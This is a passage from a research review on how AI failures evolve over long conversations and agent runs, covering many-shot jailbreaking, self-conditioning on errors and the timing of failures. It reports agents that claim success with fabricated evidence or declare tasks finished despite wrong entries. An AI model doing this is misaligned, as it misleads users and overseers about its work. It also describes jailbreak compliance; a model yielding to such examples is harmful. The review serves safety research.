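With the same slope, the undesirable reply is 55 times as likely without training as with it after one example, but only 1.3 times as likely after 256. The effect of training still looks constant on the plot because the ratio of negative log-probabilities is always 2. With the flatter slope, that ratio grows from 2 to 8, so the effect looks larger on the plot, but the ratio of probabilities still falls.

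The power law also describes the probability of particular replies, but a model can fail with many other wordings. A hazard is the risk of failure in conversations that have not failed yet, whereas the researchers filled these inputs with failures. The curve shows how a model responds to a given history, but not how often ordinary conversations produce such a history or how the risk changes from one turn to the next.

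### What newer models do with examples

In later experiments, training also changed the slope. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to respond appropriately after long series of bad examples. In a test with insults, the slope went from −0.013 to about zero. In one of three tests with harmful requests, it remained negative, at −0.011, so additional examples still had some effect. The 2024 study's targeted training used at most ten examples, while the new training used between 8 and 65, which may explain the different result. The tests stopped at 48 examples because the model's context window is short, so they don't show whether the slope stays near zero over hundreds of examples.

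Ordinary safety training seems to have a more limited effect. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after such training. The training had lowered the starting probability of harmful behaviour but had not reduced how readily the model learned that behaviour from examples.

Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, tested four open models with up to 128 examples. As the share of harmful examples rose, Gemma 4 31B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Llama 3.1 8B complied with more harmful requests, while gpt-oss-20b's compliance rate stayed low. The choice between gpt-oss-20b and Gemma therefore matters more when many of the examples are harmful than when few are, at least in percentage points.

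The risk can depend on harmless exchanges in the conversation and the order of the examples, as well as the number of bad examples. Adding harmless exchanges made Llama and Gemma less likely to comply with a harmful request, had no clear effect on OLMo and made gpt-oss-20b slightly more likely to comply. At an earlier stage of OLMo's training, harmless exchanges had raised its compliance rate, but this effect disappeared after the model was trained on human or AI preferences between replies. In the three susceptible models, recent examples had more influence than older ones, and rearranging the same examples changed the compliance rate by roughly 13 to 35 percentage points.

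The effect of adding examples can reverse. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), four small models improved at ordinary tasks with the first examples, then got worse as more were added. A statistical model with only a linear term for the number of examples would miss this reversal.

### Do errors cause more errors?

Researchers supplied the examples in these studies, but in a long task a model also produces its own, including bad ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's past errors make it more likely to err again, a form of self-conditioning.

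The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn it gets one word, looks up that word's number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models were almost always right on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best of the seven in the main test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

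Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately, regardless of earlier mistakes. If the correct total is 50 but the model has written 40, and the next word is worth 7, then 47 counts as correct. Accuracy by this measure also fell as the task went on.

Runs with many past errors could do worse later even if earlier errors had no effect on later ones. Suppose half of all runs have a 5% chance of an error at every turn and the other half have a 25% chance, regardless of what happened before. The chance of an error at turn 2 is then 22% after an error at turn 1 and 14% after a correct first turn. The chances differ only because a run with an error at turn 1 is more likely to be one of the error-prone runs. This is the sorting described earlier, except that here the error-prone runs stay in the data.

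To separate the two explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Because the researchers set the number of past errors, it could not reflect how error-prone the run was. The history was always the same length, so length could not explain differences in accuracy between error rates.

Most of the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even when their history contained no errors, which suggests that length itself reduces accuracy. Accuracy dropped further as the share of inserted errors rose, an effect called self-conditioning. Scaling up largely fixed the length problem over this range, but not self-conditioning. Very large models, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, but inserted errors still made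 them less accurate.

By contrast, Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every earlier answer was right, provided reasoning was switched on. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may train a model to produce the right answer instead of continuing a pattern, and these models work through each turn afresh because their input leaves out reasoning from earlier turns. Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did not remove the effect of earlier errors. Hiding older turns reduced it, but this works only for tasks in which the latest total is all that matters.

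Inserted errors may not affect a model in the same way as its own errors. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained models to correct inserted errors and found that the training carried over poorly to errors the models made themselves. The models often detected an error and then repeated it.

Evidence from realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed agent runs and judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% to 48% of failures, depending on the benchmark. Those records can't show whether the first error caused the later ones or the task was just hard. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that agents built on small models tend to repeat a tool call they have just seen fail, and that an error message quoting the failed call makes repetition about twice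 as likely.

### A constant hazard ratio with a growing error rate

Self-conditioning can make a factor present from the start matter more over time without violating the proportional-hazards assumption for first failures. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of an error at each turn until it makes one, and a 20% chance at every turn after that. Suppose also that using a second language doubles these chances to 2% and 40%.

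| Turn | Hazard ratio for the first error | Error rate, first language | Error rate, second language | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.2% | 2.8% | 2.3 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.6% | 8.3% | 3.1 |
| 50 | 2 | 8.4% | 25.9% | 3.1 |

The ratio of error rates grows because more runs in the second language than in the first already contain an error. It returns toward 2 once nearly all runs in both languages contain one. A study that stops each run at its first error would correctly report a constant ratio but miss the growing gap that users experience.

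In the running-sum results, the runs that could still make their first error at turn 100 have no earlier errors, so the error-free condition is the closest match to a first-failure hazard. The drop in accuracy with inserted errors shows what happens after the first failure.

### Errors that stay in the world

In the running-sum task, a past error exists only as text. An agent's error can also leave a wrong entry in a database or a message in someone's inbox, and deleting the error from the history doesn't undo that. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) varied the agent's history and the state of the environment separately.

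In the first experiment, an agent filling in a grid, such as a weekly plan, had entered a wrong value. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then took over from 319 such points with different versions of the history. The score was the share of the next few entries that were correct at the end.

| History | Correct entries |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50% |
| Error replaced, as if the agent had entered the correct value | 44% |
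| Error kept, with a neutral note added | 51% |
| Error kept, with a note giving the correct value | 66% |

The second and fourth versions both contained the correct value, but only the note helped. An agent has little reason to return to a step that appears complete, which could explain part of the loss in the cleaned version. But about two thirds of that loss came from entries the edit didn't mention, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for it. The two versions also differ in several other ways, such as who appears to be speaking, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of truthfulness.

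The second experiment used simulated everyday apps. The researchers independently varied whether the history reported that a database change had succeeded or failed and whether the database actually contained the change. The table shows how often the same two models completed the whole task.

| | History reports success | History reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change is in the database | 49% | 38% |
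| Change is missing | 28% | 45% |

A report of success raised the completion rate by about 10 points when it was true and lowered it by 17 points when it was false. In six of eight models, the effect clearly depended on the state of the database. The wording of the two reports also differed, which may account for some of the gap.

So an operator who cleans up an agent's history to prevent self-conditioning should first check what effects the errors left in the work. Among the runs that supplied the first experiment, agents declared 1,074 finished, and in 393 of those the grid held a wrong value that the agent's own records listed as successfully entered.

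### Which starting factors fade and which grow

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, proposed a simple way to combine a starting tendency with history. In their model, the log odds of a behaviour are a starting value plus evidence from the examples, with each further example adding less:

log odds after n examples = starting value + b × n^(1−α)

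Log odds map to probabilities along an S-shaped curve, so behaviour changes slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off. In tests of personality traits with Llama 3.1 8B, the predicted probabilities had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured ones.

If a factor changes only the starting value, its odds ratio stays constant as examples accumulate, but its probability ratio shrinks as the behaviour becomes common. If a factor changes *b*, the weight of the evidence, its odds ratio grows with every example.

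An opening instruction may change how much earlier steps affect a model's next action. In *History Anchors* (2026), models chose an action after a history with three harmful steps. With a neutral prompt, GPT-5.4 chose an unsafe action in none of 100 scenarios, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 76%. Adding one sentence to the prompt raised GPT-5.4's rate to 93%. Attributing that increase to the history would also require measuring the effect of the same sentence after harmless steps.

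An early instruction can also affect later tasks through what the model saves to memory. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user told GPT-5.6 in one session to prioritize speed, and the model saved a note about it. In later tasks, the note raised the rate of unsafe actions from 18% to 30% in one comparison and from 7% to 29% in another. When the model received the full transcript of the earlier session instead of the note, the rate stayed close to its level with no memory.

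None of these studies followed several starting factors through a long conversation, so what follows is inference. A factor should tend to fade if it appears once and later messages counteract it. Assigned personas and the greater weight of recent examples fit this description. A factor should tend to grow if it leads the model to leave behind something that raises later risk, such as a wrong guess, a standing permission in a note or a bad database entry. An ambiguous first request could therefore do more damage at turn 20 than at turn 1. The user's language can act in both ways, because every new message renews it while earlier misunderstandings accumulate. Models that reason before answering may show less of this growth when past errors are only text, but the database results suggest that they still depend on an accurate record of what has been done.

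Researchers could test whether a factor in the opening instructions still affects replies directly late in a conversation or acts through the conversation history. They would generate conversations with and without the factor, swap the instructions just before turn 40, and compare the next replies. If failures are more common when the new instructions contain the factor, it still acts directly, and an operator can remove that effect by editing the instructions. If failures are instead more common in conversations that began with the factor, editing the instructions at turn 40 is too late to remove the risk.

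## Do early and late failures differ in kind?

Suppose one agent fails at turn 2 and another at turn 40. Their failures could differ in type, such as a false promise and an ignored refusal. They could look the same but have different causes. They could also need different remedies, so that a safeguard against one would not prevent the other.

These differences don't always occur together. For example, a sales agent can make false promises before it starts ignoring customers' refusals, but the same remedy, such as having a second model check each reply against the rules, might prevent both. Researchers have tested remedies least, even though they are what operators care about most.

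### A separate hazard for each type

The cause-specific hazard is the chance of failing in one particular way at turn *t*, among conversations that have not yet failed in any way:

hⱼ(t) = Pr(T = t and the failure is of type j | T ≥ t)

If every failure has exactly one type, these hazards add up to the total hazard:

h(t) = h₁(t) + h₂(t) + …

Type *j* then makes up a share hⱼ(t)/h(t) of the failures at turn *t*. That share can grow just because another type becomes rarer, as in this invented example.

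| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard of an impulsive failure | 8% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Hazard of a failure from fatigue | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Share of failures from fatigue | 11% | 33% | 67% |

Fatigue goes from a ninth of all failures to two thirds, although its hazard never changes and no new type appears.

A shift in the mix of failure types can also change a risk factor's combined hazard ratio, as in the earlier example of false promises and ignored refusals. The combined ratio is an average of the factor's hazard ratios for each type, weighted by that type's share of failures when the factor is absent.

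### Impulse early, fatigue late

The marshmallow study is the most detailed attempt to classify failures by when they happen. Bogdanov and colleagues tested eight models under 64 conditions each, for a total of 84,540 runs. The conditions varied the age of the agent's persona, how much it was said to crave the treat, whether it could see its peers' choices, and whether it had to question itself before acting.

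When an agent gave in, the researchers saved the reasoning it had written just before. Gemini 3.0 Flash sorted these rationales into seven categories, and two of the researchers checked 200 of them, with good agreement (a kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect). The final set had 13,780 labelled rationales.

Impulse or craving accounted for 42.6% of the rationales in steps 0 to 5, but only 16.0% in the last six steps (14 to 19). In those last steps, cost-benefit reasoning accounted for 42.4% and fatigue for 19.7%. Over the whole study, the shares were 37.4% for impulse or craving, 34.4% for cost-benefit reasoning and 10.6% for fatigue.

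These shares don't show whether any hazard rose, but other published figures allow a rough estimate. Rationales that gave reasons both for waiting and for eating made up 0.8% of rationales in the early steps, 2.1% in the middle and 2.8% in the late steps, averaging about 1.25%. These rates, combined with the chi-squared statistic for that difference (55.59), imply that about 70% of failures came in steps 0 to 5, 22% in steps 6 to 13 and 8% in steps 14 to 19.

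| Stated reason | Average hazard per step, steps 0–13 | Average hazard per step, steps 14–19 |
|---|---|---|
| Impulse | 0.47% | 0.04% |
| Cost-benefit | 0.40% | 0.11% |
| Fatigue | 0.12% | 0.05% |

All three hazards seem to have fallen, with impulse falling furthest. Because the published rates are rounded, the late share of failures could be anywhere from about 5% to 12%, but all three hazards fall across that range. Fatigue therefore became a more common explanation among failures while becoming a rarer event. (Its hazard could still have been low at first and peaked in the middle.)

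There are two possible exceptions. Confusion about the rules appeared mainly in late failures, so its hazard probably did rise, but it accounted for only 218 rationales. Fatigue failures could also have risen in Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small without showing up in the pooled figures. In those two models, fatigue was more common than in the others, and the total hazard rose again in steps 14 to 19.

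### What the stated reasons are worth

Bogdanov and colleagues treat the models' rationales for not waiting for the marshmallow as text that accompanies a failure, rather than as evidence of its cause. They think the models probably reproduce the way people talk about self-control. The task also limits which excuses are plausible, since an agent that hasn't waited yet can't credibly complain about a long wait. They leave open which of these explains the shift in rationales between early and late failures.

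Comparing agents with and without visible peers suggests that the reasons agents give for failing depend on what is in the prompt. Agents that could see their peers cited them in 5.0% of failures, and isolated agents never did. Yet the two groups had almost equal odds of failing, and the reported p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.98 to 1.04 for the odds ratio. If the failures blamed on peers would not have happened otherwise, visible peers would have raised the failure rate by about 5%. Many of the agents that blamed their peers would probably have given in anyway and offered another reason.

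Differences between models may also explain part of the shift. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which tended to fail early, produced 4,545 of the rationales, and 47.3% of these cited impulse. If models that often cite impulse fail early and models that more often cite cost-benefit reasoning fail later, the pooled mix of rationales will change over time even if each model's own mix stays the same.

Differences between models are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Gemini, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama cited impulse in about half of their failures or more, while the other five models averaged about 20%. For these differences alone to explain why impulse was cited in 16% of late failures, nearly all late failures would have to come from those five models. But Llama is one of the two models whose hazard rose late. Researchers could settle this by comparing early and late rationales within each model and persona.

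### Checking the failure times

The study's reported median failure time among agents that gave in is about 17 steps, which seems late because about 35% of them gave in at the first step. The restricted mean of 16.47 steps, described earlier as an average out of 20, is inconsistent with a 20-step limit because the 82.45% of agents that held out would alone contribute 16.49 steps to the mean.

With a limit of 19 steps, the restricted mean would imply that agents that gave in did so at step 4.6 on average, which fits the estimate that most failures came early. That average also rules out the reported median of 17, because if half of the failures came at step 17 or later, the average would be at least 8.5. The figure of 17 may instead be an average of the medians from the separate conditions, including agents that never gave in.

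### Personas and remedies by type of failure

The study's constant odds ratio of 8.65 for child personas, relative to adults, has a counterpart of 5.60 for senior personas.

The rationales suggest that these ratios may not be the same at every step. Agents with a child persona cited impulse in 53.8% of failures, compared with 18.7% for agents with a senior persona, and cost-benefit reasoning in 11.6%, compared with 63.8%. Combining these shares with the odds ratios gives agents with a child persona about 4.4 times the hazard of an impulsive failure that agents with a senior persona had, and about 0.3 times the hazard of a cost-benefit failure.

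If both ratios stayed constant while the mix of failure types shifted, the combined ratio between the two personas would shrink. Suppose that, among senior personas, impulse fell from 30% of early failures to 10% of late ones, while cost-benefit reasoning rose from 50% to 75%. The child persona's combined hazard ratio would fall from about 2.1 to 1.1. These shares are invented, but fitting a model with persona-by-step terms to the study's data would show whether the ratio fell in a similar way.

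Bogdanov and colleagues recommend different safeguards for early and late failures. They tested one plausible safeguard against impulsive choices, making agents question themselves before acting. The share of failures attributed to impulse was 35.6% when self-questioning was mandatory and 39.4% when it was optional, which might suggest that it restrained impulses.

Self-questioning also raised the odds of giving in by 10%. The hazard of impulsive failures therefore barely changed (1.10 × 35.6/39.4 ≈ 0.99), while the hazard of cost-benefit failures rose by about a fifth (1.10 × 36.1/32.6 ≈ 1.22). Self-questioning seems to have added cost-benefit failures without preventing impulsive ones.

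Removing persona text from the prompt worked much better. It suppressed the early spike in failures, and removing two parts of the text together raised the completion rate to nearly 100%. But late failures occurred in only about 1.3% of runs in the main experiment, so this completion rate doesn't show how many late failures the removal prevented.

### When an error begins and when it shows

A failure that appears late may have begun early. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67% of the run. They also cite a larger study of coding agents that found a similar pattern.

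In that study, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, examined 1,184 failed runs by seven models on command-line tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people reviewed each run and decided on the final ones. They recorded three dates:

| Event | Median step |
|---|---|
| Decisive error, which led to the eventual failure | 7 |
| Lock-in, after which the agent never recovered | 12 |
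| First visible sign of the error | 16 |

The median failed run lasted 27 steps. We can't subtract these medians to find the typical delay, because the first two differ by five steps while the median gap within a run was only one step. The first visible sign can also be dated only in runs that had one.

In one run, GPT-5 tried to enter a project folder at step 2. The command failed without an error message, and the agent built a website in the wrong place. The first visible error came at step 23, when the version-control program reported that the folder was not a repository. A researcher who used only that error would count this as a late failure.

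Dating errors by when they become visible can make a constant effect look as if it changes. Suppose errors begin at a rate of 5% per step on two kinds of task, but become visible immediately on the first kind and ten steps later on the second. A study that counts visible errors would find a hazard ratio of 0 for the second kind relative to the first during the first ten steps, and 1 afterward. If the study dated errors by when they began, the ratio would be 1 throughout.

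Even the step where an error begins depends on who labels it. Wang and colleagues compared their labels with human labels for 88 runs. They looked for the earliest fault that led to the failure, while the human labels mark the step whose correction would have avoided it. The two labels matched exactly in 40 runs, and Wang and colleagues chose an earlier step in 37 and a later one in 11. Often the plan already contained the wrong assumption, and the step that people labeled decisive only acted on it.

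The cause of an error can also affect how long it stays hidden. In Wang and colleagues' data, fabricated facts led to a visible failure after a median of 5 steps, compared with 8.5 for misread observations. The data included only ten misread observations, so the difference is uncertain. If it's real, misread observations will be more common among failures that surface late, even if both kinds of error begin at the same time.

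### Late symptoms of early errors

Some late behaviour differs in kind from early behaviour but has an early cause. In 26% of the failed coding runs, the agent eventually claimed success with fabricated evidence. Zhao and colleagues found that 84% of this fabrication began at or after lock-in, and they describe it as a response to failure rather than a cause of it. However, this timing partly follows from the definition of lock-in, because an agent that starts inventing results has usually stopped trying to recover.

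Checking claims of success near the end of a run would expose many of these fabrications, but it would not complete the task. Reducing failures requires dealing with the earlier errors. The most common cause of decisive errors was an unverified assumption (30.7%), followed by missing knowledge (24.0%) and a neglected requirement (14.9%). Zhao and colleagues did not compare the causes of early and late decisive errors, so the early median doesn't show that early errors differ in kind from late ones.

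Mistakes alone don't separate failed runs from successful ones, since 71% of successful runs recovered from at least one error. Agents responded to at least one warning sign in 92% of successful runs, but only 37% of failed runs had such a response before lock-in. Wang and colleagues found evidence against the error before the visible failure in 72% of their failed runs, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. For many failures that surface late, it may be most useful to ask why the agent missed the earlier warning.

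The software around the agents produced a clearer case of a different kind of failure. In 26 of 58 runs of one multi-agent system, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Better reasoning by the agents would not have fixed the program. In 21 of the 25 runs, the original label still named an agent other than the coordinator as the one at fault.

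Wang and colleagues report that edits by a GPT-4 coding agent eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. They credit these figures to *SWE-agent*, a 2024 paper by Yang, Jimenez and colleagues.

Self-conditioning could explain the drop, but a mix of easy and impossible edits would explain it just as well. The two rates imply that about 22% of first attempts failed. If 9.5% of all edits were impossible and the rest always succeeded in the end, impossible edits would make up 43% of the edits whose first attempt failed. The success rate after a failure would then be 57%, even if the first failure didn't make later attempts less likely to succeed.

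### Do errors become more random?

Errors can also differ in whether a model makes the same one every time. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues tested whether longer reasoning makes errors more random. They divided the error on each question into a systematic part and a random part:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ between attempts. The researchers call the random share of the total error "error-incoherence":

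error-incoherence = variance / error

The table applies their squared-difference version of this measure to invented answers to a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is A.

| Answers over many attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Random share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| 40% A, 60% B | 1.20 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
| 40% A, 20% each for B, C and D | 1.20 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |
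| 90% A, 10% B | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 attempts per question or task from models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3. The tests covered science, general knowledge, coding and AI safety. Errors were more random on questions where models reasoned longer or took more actions.

Harder questions also take longer, so the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. On the science questions and coding tasks, the longer half had a clearly higher random share, although accuracy was similar. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly lowered the random share for every model except Sonnet 4. The increase therefore seems to be linked to attempts that happen to run long, rather than to extra reasoning in general.

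An online post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, offers another explanation for the split. A long chain of plausible reasoning may be able to justify more of the answer choices than a short one. The increase would then come from the questions rather than from a weakness in the models. The correlation still holds, but its cause is uncertain.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) criticizes the measure itself more strongly. RobertM objected that a model with very few errors can still receive a high score, as the last row of the table shows. A high random share therefore doesn't make a model safe, and RobertM argued that it can't support predictions about whether a superintelligent AI would pursue harmful goals. A coauthor of the "Hot Mess" paper agreed in a reply that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated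 the implications. The revised paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence".

These tests compare short attempts with long ones rather than early errors with late ones within an attempt, which is their main limitation for this question. Only one experiment came close to the second comparison. In small models trained to imitate a step-by-step mathematical procedure, the random share of the errors rose as the steps went on. Those models had at most about 5 million parameters and did only this task, so the result may not carry over to agents.

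An error can also be random between runs but consistent within one. In the website task, the agent entered the wrong folder and then wrote page after page there, though another attempt might have entered the right one. The error would look random if we compared final results across runs, but systematic if we read this run from step 7 onward.

### Using remedies to tell failures apart

When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance (random error) fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias (systematic error) stayed the same. In the second row of the table, averaging four answers would reduce the variance from 0.48 to 0.12, but the total error would only fall from 1.20 to 0.84. An agent that has already sent an email can't average that action with other attempts, so late errors may be harder to fix even when they are random.

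A third post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, proposes sorting failures by what prevents them. If repeating the relevant information just before a decision prevents the failure, the agent had lost track of that information. If giving the agent a way to ask for more information prevents the failure, the agent had failed to look. Failures that neither remedy prevents may reflect a problem with the model's values. The post predicts that losing track becomes more common as the context grows, while the other two stay roughly constant, but offers no data.

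Zhao and colleagues' test of a monitor gives some reason to think that failures with different causes need different remedies. The monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the opening part of each run and judged whether the agent was already past recovery. When the researchers also showed it the task's requirements, its detection rate rose from 3% to 22% for failures caused by neglected requirements, but only from 38% to 42% for failures caused by the environment. However, the test measured detection rather than prevention, and the monitor flagged at most 8.7% of failures before lock-in.

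To test the post's prediction, researchers could save runs shortly before early and late errors and continue each one many times, with and without a reminder of the requirements. The runs without the reminder are needed because some would succeed on a second attempt anyway. If the reminder prevented 10% of early failures and 60% of late ones, an operator would have good reason to add it late in a task, even if the failures looked identical and the agents gave the same reasons for them.
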